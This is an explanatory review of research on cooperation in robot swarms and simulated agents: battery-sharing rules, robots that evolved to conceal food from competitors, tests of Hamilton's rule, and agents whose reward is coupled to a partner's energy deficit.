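Any donation between 25% and 40% strands both robots. Leaving them with equal charge takes a donation in that range, so it is the worst choice here, although it may look like the fairest.

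Two helpers with 50% charge each would do better. Each uses 5% on the detour, gives 20% and keeps 25%, while the recipient gets the 20% it needs, so all three reach the charger. Recruiting as many donors as the need requires therefore helps, provided they do not block one another.

Counting working robots may understate the value of a rescue if the stranded robot is holding up the whole swarm. A designer might then accept losing a donor to free the others. But a donor that stops with a little charge left still signals, so it can become the next robot to hold up the swarm.

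### Who gives and who goes without

Designers can prevent many of these failures with a donor threshold, the charge below which a robot does not give. Ngo and Schiøler used one in their simulations. Each robot carried eight batteries of 100 energy units each. It gave one battery on request if it had more than 500 units, went to the charging station when it had less than 200, and stopped to wait for help if it had less than 100 and could not reach the station.

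In a trial with five robots and no charging station, robot C gave a battery to robot E, which had the most demanding work. C died first, while E lasted as long as any other robot. Ngo and Schiøler attribute C's early death to its help, but one battery is only an eighth of a full load. Losing it can hardly explain on its own why C lasted about a fifth as long as robot A, especially as they say C used energy more slowly than A.

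In a trial with six robots and a charging station, no robot died in 2,000 steps. One robot received a battery at step 278 and reached the station at step 405. However, in an arena of this size the robots could also get back to the station without sharing batteries, and Ngo and Schiøler report deaths without sharing only in a larger arena. The trial is therefore weak evidence that sharing prevented deaths.

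Four of the seven donated batteries came from the two robots that needed the station least often, and neither robot received any. The burden was more even in a trial twice as long, where the same two robots gave three of 14 batteries and received two.

A threshold can also leave a robot stranded among neighbours that could help. If the threshold is 500 units and five neighbours each have 450, none can donate. Lowering the threshold to 300 would let each give one battery and still have at least 200, the level at which a robot heads for the station. By contrast, the nearest-donor rule in Timmis and colleagues' simulation capped each donation but set no minimum for the donor's remaining energy, so a robot with 1,800 joules could give 1,500 and be left unable to move.

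A fixed threshold also does not account for how far the donor is from the charger. A donor next to the charger can safely give away almost everything, while one at the far edge of the site may need most of its charge to get back. A robot at the edge is also likely to have fewer donors within range when it needs energy itself. Ngo and Schiøler did not report trials with different thresholds, so these effects follow from the rules but are untested.

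In Zhao and Rossiter (2021), *Cannibalism, altruism and trophallaxis strategies among self-sustainable swarm robots*, energy could flow from the weak to the strong as well. Their simulated robots explored a map and collected food for energy. The researchers ran each of these strategies 1,000 times:

| Strategy | What happens when a strong robot meets a weak one | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | They even out their energy | Finished the task in about 10% less time |
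| "Altruism" | The weak robot keeps enough to get home and gives the rest to the strong one | Explored 10–15% more ground, with no robots lost |
| "Cannibalism" | The strong robot takes everything and the weak one dies | Explored 20–30% more ground, but slowly |

Under equal sharing, the robots stayed close to their base because none had enough energy for a long trip. Under the "altruistic" rule, the weak robot gives energy away but keeps what it needs to get home. Draining weak robots looks best if the designer counts only the ground explored. Zhao and Rossiter therefore recommend it for cheap, biodegradable robots on large tasks that are not urgent.

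### False calls for help

Sharing rules of this kind depend on the requesting robot actually needing energy. Trials with physical robots have confirmed that a partly failed robot can hold up a swarm, and in simulations, donors have failed after giving away too much energy. But Timmis and colleagues tested only robots that had lost power, and Ngo and Schiøler's robots asked only when they were low, so neither study tested false requests. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that large self-organising systems need a response to "rogue units" as well as failed ones, but they did not build one.

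Suppose one robot in the ten-robot swarm has a faulty gauge that always reads 400 joules, and the other nine have 5,000 joules each. Under the nearest-donor rule, no robot can refuse to give, so each of the nine could give 1,500 joules three times and end up with 500. Together they would lose 40,500 joules in 27 transfers.

If the faulty robot's only problem were a bad gauge, its 5,000-joule battery would soon be full and unable to take more energy. A leaking battery would be worse, because it would never fill up. The robot's calls would then be accurate, but giving it energy would be pointless. A robot that falsely called for energy could have a similar effect by spending the donated energy on its own work. Nobody would need to program this deception, since robots competing for food have evolved to conceal it. Even when a call leads to no transfer, the donors use energy on the trip and spend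 time away from their tasks.

A donor threshold limits how much energy a robot can lose to a false call. Under Ngo and Schiøler's rule, a full robot can give three batteries before it drops to 500 units and stops giving, so a false call can take at most 300 of its 800 units. If there is a charging station, however, the donor can recharge and give again, so the drain can continue indefinitely. Donors could keep a record of their gifts and refuse a robot that asks too often, but they might also refuse robots like E, which asked for help because its work used more energy.

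The CapBot's hardware partly guards against robots that exaggerate their need, because charge flows only from the higher voltage to the lower. A robot at 2.5 volts that pretended to be empty would lose charge to a helper at 2 volts. A robot with less charge than its helper could still exaggerate, but it could take charge only until the two were equal. Liu and colleagues plan to let robots give charge to others at a higher voltage, which would make sharing more flexible but remove this safeguard.

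## Robots evolved to compete for food

In the energy-sharing swarms, designers wrote the rules for when one robot gives charge to another. Researchers who use artificial evolution do not set such rules in advance. They start with robots that behave at random, score them on a task and build each new generation from altered copies of the best scorers. How the robots come to treat one another then depends largely on whose success the researchers reward.

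*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes a study of groups of ten robots whose food source had room for about eight. Each robot could emit a blue light that the others could see. The robots had no built-in rule about when to use it.

### From random behaviour to foraging

The arena was three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each. The robots drove on two tracks and had a camera with a 360-degree view, floor sensors and a ring of blue lights that they could use without penalty.

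A small neural network controlled each robot. Eight of its 11 inputs gave the amount of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view, two registered food and poison, and one was a constant. The three outputs set the speed of each track and switched the robot's light on or off. Every input was connected directly to every output, so 33 connection weights determined the robot's behaviour. An artificial genome encoded these weights in 264 bits.

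Each generation went through the same steps:

1. The program placed 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. The first generation had random genomes.
2. Each group foraged in ten one-minute trials. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison.
3. The program ranked all 1,000 robots by their own scores and kept the best 200.
4. It paired their genomes at random, sometimes swapped sections between them, and flipped each bit with a probability of 1%, which changes two or three bits per genome on average.
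5. It distributed the 1,000 new robots among the groups at random, so members of a group were no more alike than robots from different groups.

Mitri and colleagues ran this process in a physics simulation for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times from new random genomes. With physical robots in a single arena, the trials would have taken almost a year for one run and about 19 years for all 20. The set-up came from *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007). After their simulations, Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved genomes into physical robots and reported that these behaved in the same way as the simulated ones. The results on signalling, however, all come from simulated robots.

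### How the light gave the food away

Mitri and colleagues first made the robots light up at random half of the time, regardless of location. As the robots became better at finding the food and staying there, their light became concentrated around it. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than in the rest of the arena, and within about ten generations the robots had evolved to approach blue light. Biologists call such light a cue, because it informs others only as a by-product of behaviour, and reserve the term "signal" for something that has evolved because of its effect on others.

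To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light in them. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, until the robot reached it. If p₁ to p₄ are these shares of the time, the information index is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p_q · ln p_q

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It reaches its maximum, H_max = 1.39, when the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter. The index is then 0, and it reaches 1 if the food always lies in the quarter with the same rank.

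In the main experiment, the genome also controlled the light. The robots still lit up about half of the time in the first three generations, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have this value if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time. Blue light was therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to the food.

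Robots then began to lose feeding time by revealing where the food was. Eight robots can feed at once, so a robot feeding alone loses no time if its light attracts seven others. If all ten arrive, they compete for eight places, and each can feed only 80% of the time on average. Robots also pushed one another off the food. Because the program selected robots by their individual scores, those that stayed dark while feeding tended to leave more offspring.

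The index fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, the robots were significantly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and in almost every generation they were also less likely to light up near the food than in the rest of the arena. Lighting up elsewhere also helped hide the food, because it weakened the link between blue light and feeding robots.

### Why concealment stayed incomplete

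The robots never stopped giving the food away altogether. At the end they still lit up near it about 12% of the time, and blue light still attracted them slightly. The researchers explain this by the way signallers and followers affect each other's evolution:

1. While blue light is a good guide to food, robots that follow it score well, so attraction to the light spreads.
2. A robot that lights up while feeding then draws a crowd and loses points, so selection strongly favours darkness near the food.
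3. As more robots go dark, blue light becomes a poorer guide, and following it brings less advantage.
4. Attraction weakens, so a robot that still lights up near the food draws fewer rivals and loses less. Selection removes such robots only slowly, and mutation keeps producing new ones.

Mitri and colleagues measured attraction by placing each robot near a stationary robot with its light on. Each robot's score was the share of tests in which it moved closer minus the share in which it moved away. The average score was 0.2 when the robots lit up at random and 0.06, or six more approaches than retreats per hundred tests, when lighting could evolve.

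The order of events supports their explanation, because attraction began to fall around generation 36, after the information had dropped. Other evidence is weaker. If the explanation is right, selection against lighting up near food should be stronger when attraction is stronger, but the correlation between the two averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

The researchers also tested the role of mutation by lowering the rates of mutation and genetic mixing a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots near the food then lit up 8% of the time, down from 12%, so mutation had probably maintained some of the lighting. But the information index did not fall significantly. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to better foraging, which brought more robots to the food. That can be only part of the reason. The concentration of robots there rose by about a tenth while each robot's lighting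 fell by a third, so the total light at the food should still have dropped by roughly a quarter.

Weak selection left a very mixed population. The proportions below cover all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 runs. The middle figure in each half of the table is the remainder.

| Behaviour | Share of robots |
|---|---|
| Never lit up near the food | 61.5% |
| Lit up near the food, for up to half of their time there | 27.3% |
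| Lit up near the food for more than half of their time there | 11.2% |
| Tended to move away from blue light | 32.6% |
| Neutral, or attracted at up to twice the average | 31.3% |
| Attracted at more than twice the average | 36.1% |

The average attraction in this population was only 0.05, so a robot in the last row may have had a mild preference for blue light. Some robots may also be in the wrong row by chance, because a robot with no preference could easily score a few hundredths above or below zero over its 100 tests.

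These unrelated robots foraged less well as a group when they could light up. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) reports a 4.7% loss in performance compared with robots whose lights did not work. She attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to light, which scored about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots with the best response. However, raising that small group to the best score would improve the overall average by only a little over 2%, less than half of the loss. The rest may come from smaller differences among the other robots.

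### When honest signals evolve

Two changes could remove the advantage of hiding food. The robots in a group could be clones, so that helping a neighbour helps an identical genome. Alternatively, the program could select whole groups by their average score, so that a robot benefits when its neighbours feed. Floreano and colleagues compared all four combinations in 2007, running each combination 20 times for 500 generations with 100 colonies of ten robots.

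| Members of a colony | Selection by | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | Light near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in eight |
| Clones | Individual score | The same two kinds of signal, with less light near the poison |
| Unrelated | Colony score | The same two kinds of signal, with less light near the poison |
| Unrelated | Individual score | Light mainly away from the food |

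Working lights raised the robots' performance by 7% to 17% in the first three cases and lowered it in the fourth. Either change was therefore enough to make signalling useful.

Under colony selection, the program copied robots from the best 20 colonies, regardless of each robot's own score. If a robot's light raises the number of feeding robots from four to eight, the colony feeds twice as fast. The signaller's genome then has a better chance of surviving, even if the crowd later pushes the signaller away. But a poor forager can also reproduce if its companions do well, which may be why unrelated robots selected by colony had the lowest scores of all when their lights did not work.

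Robots sometimes evolved an honest signal that was worse than the alternative. When colonies of clones were selected as groups, those that lit up near the food scored about 32% higher than those that lit up near the poison. Yet once either system was well established, no run switched to the other in the last 200 generations. The signal and the response would have to change together, because robots that avoid blue light would drive one another away from the food if they started lighting up there. In the two intermediate cases, where robots lit up near the poison only about a fifth of the time, four runs switched to signalling food.

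Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, then varied relatedness in smaller steps. They used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and selected robots by individual score. Relatedness, r, was the probability that another member of a robot's group was its clone. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, 42 of the 56 ordered pairs are clones, so r is 0.75. They tested five values of r from 0 to 1, with 30 runs of each.

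The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their light indicated where the food was (a correlation of 0.58), and the better they foraged (0.64). Foraging did not improve with relatedness when the robots were blind to blue light, which suggests that communication caused the improvement. More closely related robots lit up more near the food and less elsewhere, but not more often overall. When the researchers deducted 0.04 points for each time step with the light on, the links between relatedness, reliability and foraging were similar.

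The amount of signalling is a poor measure of honesty. Runs with more light signalling had higher scores among clones but lower scores among unrelated robots. A swarm designer who only counted signals could not tell whether the robots were helping or hindering one another.

Bacteria show a comparable pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that, in a selection experiment, their chemical signalling system broke down as relatedness fell.

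### Hamilton's rule with numbers

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule in 1964 for when relatives should evolve to help one another at a cost to themselves. Helping spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is their relatedness. Cost and benefit refer to fitness, an individual's success in passing on its genes. They are difficult to measure in animals, but researchers can set them exactly in simulated robots.

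Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved 200 groups of eight small robots that earned points by pushing food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward received c points, while one that shared it received nothing and the other seven split b points equally. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations.

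One combination had a relatedness of 0.75 and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.25. Taking b as 1 point gives

rb − c = 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 = 0.5

Sharing should spread in these groups because a sharer's copies gain more, on average, than the sharer gives up. Each group had seven clones and one outsider. When a clone shares an item, it gives up 0.25 points, and its six copies receive a seventh of a point each, or 0.86 in total. The outsider has no copies in the group, so its sharing doesn't benefit its own genome. Averaged over all eight robots, a sharer's copies gain 0.75 points, three times what the sharer gives up.

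The reverse combination had a relatedness of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.75. Each group consisted of two sets of three clones and one pair, so a sharer had one or two copies among the seven recipients. For each item shared, its copies would gain 0.25 points on average, while the sharer would lose 0.75. The difference is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so robots should evolve to keep their food.

Sharing evolved as the rule predicts in every combination, becoming common where r was greater than c/b and rare where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, the same as at the start, but populations drifted apart because selection favoured neither choice. Where one type of robot became common, mutation kept some of the other type in the population.

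The researchers made the test easy in one respect, because the costs and benefits added up and did not depend on how many other robots shared. The genetics made the test harder, because mutations did not have the small, independent effects assumed in simple versions of the theory. More than 40% of the single mutations tested changed a robot's foraging by over a quarter, and in almost 60% of the cases tested, the effect of one mutation depended on another. The rule still held, although it could have failed under these conditions.

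Researchers debate how much Hamilton's rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule's most general form applies to all natural selection, even when r is 0, and is so abstract that its explanatory value is open to question. Waibel and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by fixing r, b and c in advance, so the rule made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

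*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a similar choice between private and shared rewards. A robot could push a small token alone and earn a point for itself. Large tokens took at least two robots to push and earned a point for all ten members of the group. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mainly pushed large ones, even though this reduced the pushers' own scores.

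But relatedness doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated hunters could catch hares or work together to catch stags. Even when every hunter was paired with its own clone, cooperation evolved in only four of 30 runs that began with hare hunters. The clones had no conflict of interest, but they still had to evolve the ability to coordinate. A rescue team could have a similar problem if its members share a score but have no workable way to lift an injured person together.

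### Points instead of hunger

The robots that hid their food had no need for it in the sense used for homeostatic agents, because they had no battery variable, set point or drive. The program scored them on food to select them, but their networks did not record how much they had eaten. The networks kept only a brief memory of contact with food or poison, which faded by half in about two thirds of a second. A robot that had fed for most of a trial could therefore behave the same way as one that had just arrived.

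In the Swiss experiments, each moment at the food earned a robot another point until the trial ended, so a robot never gained by giving up its place. A popular account by Abrams, *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, instead describes food as recharging the robots' batteries and poison as draining them. That would be a different experiment, because a robot with a set point for energy gains nothing by feeding once it is full, so it could leave and make room for another.

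Floreano and Keller also describe a robot that did have an energy variable. Its simulated battery lasted 50 control cycles in a trial of 150, and a nest in one corner recharged it instantly. The robot sensed its charge, but its score depended only on moving fast and keeping away from walls. After 200 generations on physical robots, the best ones explored widely and returned to the nest with about 10% of their charge left. They evolved to recharge because a robot with a flat battery could not earn more points, so this is instrumental self-preservation.

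The word "deception" also needs care. Floreano and colleagues used it in 2007 to describe the unrelated robots that lit up away from the food. Headlines about the later work included *Robots Learn to Lie* (Live Science) and *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009). In her thesis, Mitri revised the description and concluded that the robots had evolved to conceal information, not to deceive each other.

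Her thesis defines a signal as deceptive if its receivers end up worse off than if they had not perceived it, whether or not anyone intended this. The results on relatedness complicate her conclusion, because unrelated robots that could see blue light scored significantly lower than unrelated robots that could not. On average, then, seeing the light did make them worse off. This might be because other robots' lights misled them, or because some had inherited a harmful response to light, like the 2.3% with very low scores.

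Neither explanation requires a robot to intend anything. Each robot's network had 33 weights and no means of representing what another robot knew or expected. Those weights might simply have kept the light off when the floor sensors detected food, even with no other robots in the arena.

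## Agents whose drive includes a partner's energy deficit

In the evolution experiments, robots came to help one another when doing so spread copies of their own genomes. A designer can instead add part of a partner's drive directly to an agent's own. The agent then earns reward when its partner's condition improves, even if its own does not. Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling and tested it in three simulated worlds with two agents each.

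### Eat or pass

The first world imitates experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the Possessor, always has food, while the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can EAT, which makes its own energy high, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

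Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, which they named using terms from psychology, where cognitive empathy means knowing another's state and affective empathy means sharing it.

| Condition | Does the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count towards the Possessor's? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes, at half weight |
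| Full | Yes | Yes, at half weight |

With coupling, the Possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner

where w is the coupling weight, here 0.5. As in other homeostatic agents, the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next.

Each agent's own drive is the negative natural logarithm of how desirable its state is. Yoshida and Man set the desirability of high energy at 0.95 and of low energy at 0.05, which gives drives of about 0.05 and 3.00. Moving from low to high energy therefore reduces the drive by 2.94.

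Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. Passing food reduces the Possessor's drive by 2.94w, but exposes it to a 10% chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of 0.294. On a one-step calculation, passing is the better choice when w is above 0.1. If both are hungry, eating reduces the Possessor's drive by 2.94 and passing reduces it by only 2.94w, so the Possessor eats first unless w is above 1.

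The table gives the expected drive after one step with w at 0.5, leaving out the small amount that remains when both agents are well fed.

| Possessor | Partner | After EAT | After PASS | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1.47 | 0.29 | PASS |
| Low | Low | 1.47 | 2.94 | EAT |
| High | High | 0.15 | 0.29 | EAT |
| Low | High | 0.15 | 2.94 | EAT |

Looking further ahead makes passing even more attractive, because a Possessor that becomes hungry after passing can eat at the next step, while the Partner stays well fed for ten steps on average. Passing is then the better choice once w is above about 0.01. The Possessor loses very little by helping in this world, so a weight of 0.5 is far more than is needed.

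Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps. In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes did not get longer with training. A Partner that never receives food lasts about 15 steps on average under these rules. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, the Possessor kept both agents going for long episodes.

The Possessor shared food differently in the two coupled conditions. In the affective condition, it could not tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food often and gave the Partner more than it needed. In the full condition, the Possessor was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was low.

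The rules suggest that, at a weight of 0.5, seeing the Partner's state mainly benefits the Possessor. A Possessor that alternated between eating and passing would leave each agent hungry 5% of the time. One that followed the table above would pass in only 9% of steps, leaving itself hungry less than 1% of the time and the Partner hungry 9% of the time.

### Carrying food and rescuing a partner

In the second world, the Partner sits at the left end of a corridor with five positions, and the food is at the right end. The Possessor must fetch food, carry it to the Partner and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number between −1 and 1 with a set point of 0, and each agent's drive is its energy squared. Energy falls by 0.003 per step, and a piece of food adds 0.1, enough for 33 steps. Delivering one piece and walking back takes ten steps, and the Possessor needs two more to fetch and eat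 its own. The Possessor can therefore support both agents with plenty of time to spare.

Squaring the energy makes the choice depend on how low each agent's energy is. If the Possessor is holding food and has an energy of −0.3, eating reduces its drive by 0.05. The Partner is given half weight, so passing reduces the coupled drive by more than that only if the Partner's energy is below −0.55. That is almost twice the Possessor's deficit, even without counting the walk.

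Again, only coupled agents learned to share. Under affective coupling alone, the Partner's drive varied widely, probably because the Possessor fed it at many different energy levels. Feeding a Partner whose energy is above −0.05 leaves it further above the set point than it was below, so sharing food can increase both agents' drives.

The third world is a two-dimensional field in which both agents can move, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until the other feeds it. While both can move, each has a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. Energy falls by 0.001 per step and an episode ends when either agent drops below −1, so the other agent has about 300 steps to rescue it. One piece of food is enough to restore movement only within about the first 100 steps. After that, the immobilised agent needs more.

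In 20 runs per condition, uncoupled agents did not learn to help, whether or not they could observe each other's energy, and their episodes stayed short. Yoshida and Man show one rescue from the affective condition, in which an agent collects food, returns to its immobile partner and gets it moving. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found the same pattern with food worth 0.3 instead of 0.1, which makes a rescue much easier.

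Both agents in the field shared one neural network, so each was in effect a copy of the other. Being copies made the clones in the evolution experiments helpful, but it did not do so here, because each agent's rewards came only from its own drive unless the designers coupled the two agents.

### Observing a need without acting on it

The cognitive condition failed in the food-sharing world because of its design. An uncoupled Possessor does best by eating, regardless of the Partner's state, so knowing that state cannot improve its decisions. Training confirmed this calculation, but the design made any other result very unlikely.

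Starvation of the Partner also ends the episode for the Possessor, but this gives a well-fed, uncoupled Possessor no reason to share, because the reward counts only changes in drive. An agent that stays well fed earns nothing, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. An agent that earned a point for every step it survived would probably have learned to feed its Partner to prolong its own survival.

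Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed this possible incentive by letting the first agent continue after its partner's death. Sanyal's agent simulates possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome for its own internal state. It does not learn, and each part of the program can be switched off separately. In a one-step test, the agent started with energy 0.55 and its partner with 0.20.

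| | Agent's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling, agent eats | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Coupling weight 0.95, agent passes | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The agent switched from eating to passing at a coupling weight of about 0.91, far above the 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's world. The weight at which agents start to share depends on what an agent gives up by helping and how the drive is calculated.

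Sanyal also built a corridor task with food at one end and the partner at the other. Access to the partner's energy level made no difference without coupling. With coupling, the agent delivered the food at step 9 of 18. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed a false partner energy level into it, so the behaviour depended on an accurate signal reaching the drive. As Sanyal acknowledges, the program let that signal affect the agent's decisions only through the drive, so the result does not rule out observation leading to helping in a richer system.

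Coupling did not guarantee help either. The agent helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1 when moving and staying alive used little energy, but at none of them when energy demands were medium or high.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predicting a partner well is enough to make an agent cooperate in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation can benefit both players. Each agent weighted its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ. Over 25 runs of 100 rounds, pairs that learned to predict each other but had a λ of 0 never cooperated. In pairs with the same ability to predict and a λ of 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

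This concern also made agents easy to exploit. Against a partner with none, the concerned agent kept cooperating and finished 4.99 points per round behind, almost the maximum possible gap of 5. The payoffs explain why it did not stop:

- If the partner cooperates, cooperating costs the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3, so it pays when λ is above 0.4.
- If the partner defects, cooperating costs the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4, so it pays when λ is above 0.2.

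A fixed weight makes it easier to justify helping a partner that exploits the agent than one that cooperates. Homeostatic coupling could have a similar weakness, since a partner that never fetches its own food is often hungry and keeps attracting help. Yoshida and Man's experiments did not test this, because the Partner in the first two worlds could not feed itself, and both agents in the third had the same network and kind of drive.

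In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that care can develop without a coupling term. In their view, an agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep its options open over a long time. Other agents can widen those options by sharing resources and information, so protecting them helps the agent survive. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment. Such care would be an extension of instrumental self-preservation and could end when the other agent stopped being useful.

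Uncoupled agents in the two-dimensional field did not learn to help each other, even though each might eventually need the other to rescue it. One likely reason is that they gave too little weight to the distant future. Their discount factor was 0.99, so a rescue needed 500 steps later counted for less than 1% of one needed immediately, and an agent went 2,000 steps on average between accidents. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the argument of Christov-Moore and colleagues, which depends on long-term planning. Albarracin and colleagues found that planning can matter when a partner reciprocates. Against Tit-for-Tat, agents with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered one round at a time and in 95% when they considered two.

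### Inferring a partner's energy from its signals

In the experiments described so far, the simulation supplied the partner's true energy level. Real robots would have to estimate it. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that the other could observe, and had the Possessor learn to interpret it:

1. A fixed network turns each agent's energy level into its expression. Both agents have the same network.
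2. The Possessor observes its own energy and its own expression, and trains a second network, the decoder, to work out the first from the second.
3. It applies the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.
4. It calculates the Partner's drive from this estimate and adds half of it to its own.

A person who has learned what their own shivering means can similarly guess that someone else who shivers is cold.

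The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor after training, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. "Raw" means the Possessor observed the expression itself, and "decoded" means it observed the estimated energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
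| Full, raw | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed Partner that starts at its set point starves after 333 steps, so the cognitive results are about what one would expect if the Possessor never shared. Full coupling with a trained decoder extended survival about eightfold. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but its benefit in the affective condition is less certain because the intervals overlap.

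Coupled agents also survived longer with an untrained decoder, even though it converts expressions into essentially arbitrary numbers. Yoshida and Man have no full explanation. Perhaps some random decoders happened to produce a smaller estimated drive when the Partner had eaten, which would reward feeding it, while others did the opposite. Such a mixture would also account for the wide intervals.

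The method assumes that both bodies express the same state in the same way. Suppose robot A's lamp brightens as its battery charges, while robot B, a different model, has a warning lamp that brightens as its battery drains. At 20% charge, B's lamp is at 80% brightness, so A infers a deficit of 0.2 instead of 0.8. With squared deficits, A underestimates B's drive by a factor of 16 and doesn't help it. Once B has charged to 80%, its lamp dims to 20% brightness and A brings energy B hardly needs.

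*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a discussion of empathy in physical robots, suggests routing different problems through one central hub, so that a robot with a low battery and a stuck robot would both show the same red light. Teammates could easily recognise that a robot was in distress, but they would not know from the light whether to bring a battery or give a push, so the robots would need a second signal for the cause.

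Agents can also misjudge others who value things differently. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents judged how others were doing by what they themselves would have earned in the same situation. The agents earned reward for events such as eating apples and were not homeostatic. In one test, two agents in a group of five valued an apple at 2 points and the other three valued it at 1. Agents that judged others by their own rewards still divided the returns more evenly than agents that knew everyone's true rewards, with a similar total. However, neither kind of agent left more apples for those who valued them more. A robot that judged its team-mates this way might treat a battery top-up as equally useful to all of them, although a heavy carrier uses it up much faster than a small observer.

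In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the Partner could not choose its expression, so it could not make the false calls for help that threaten energy-sharing swarms. On the web page *Verum factum*, Yoshida describes current work on how communication might emerge from agents' desire to survive. Agents that controlled their own signals could make false calls, and an agent whose drive includes their energy deficit would be an obvious target.

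### Coupling in a larger team

Coupling many units together has a biological precedent. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) describes how stress signals spread between cells. A neighbour's stress molecules are the same as a cell's own, so the cell acts to reduce the stress regardless of where it started.

Experiments with larger groups of artificial agents suggest that concern for others does not ensure a fair division of work. Mohamed and colleagues tested five agents in a game called Clean Up, in which apples stop growing if nobody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no direct reward. Agents that knew the others' true rewards and benefited from their average return produced the most apples, 1,530 in total, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that were penalised for being ahead of or behind the others, and judged the others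 by their own standard, shared both apples and cleaning almost equally but produced about 12% fewer apples in total.

The benevolent agents in Clean Up could ignore who got the apples because an apple was worth the same to each agent, however many that agent had eaten. A drive that squares energy deficits would favour giving energy to the robots with the largest deficits. Giving 0.1 units of energy to a robot with a deficit of 0.8 reduces its drive by 0.15, but giving the same amount to one with a deficit of 0.2 reduces it by only 0.03. Homeostatic coupling could therefore be fairer than the benevolence in Clean Up, as long as the robots can see who is short of energy.

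Yoshida and Man and Sanyal tested only pairs of simulated agents, so the rest of this discussion is argument, not experimental evidence.

The first difficulty is choosing the weight. If a robot in a team of ten adds half of each partner's drive to its own, its partners have a combined weight of 4.5 and its own needs make up only 18% of the total. It might then neglect its battery until it too needed rescuing. Dividing the half weight among all nine partners gives each a weight of 0.056, which is too low to produce sharing according to the one-step calculation for the food-sharing world. Mohamed and colleagues observed a related dilution in one of their methods, which averaged over all the other agents when updating an agent's behaviour, so the effect on any one partner counted for less as the group grew.

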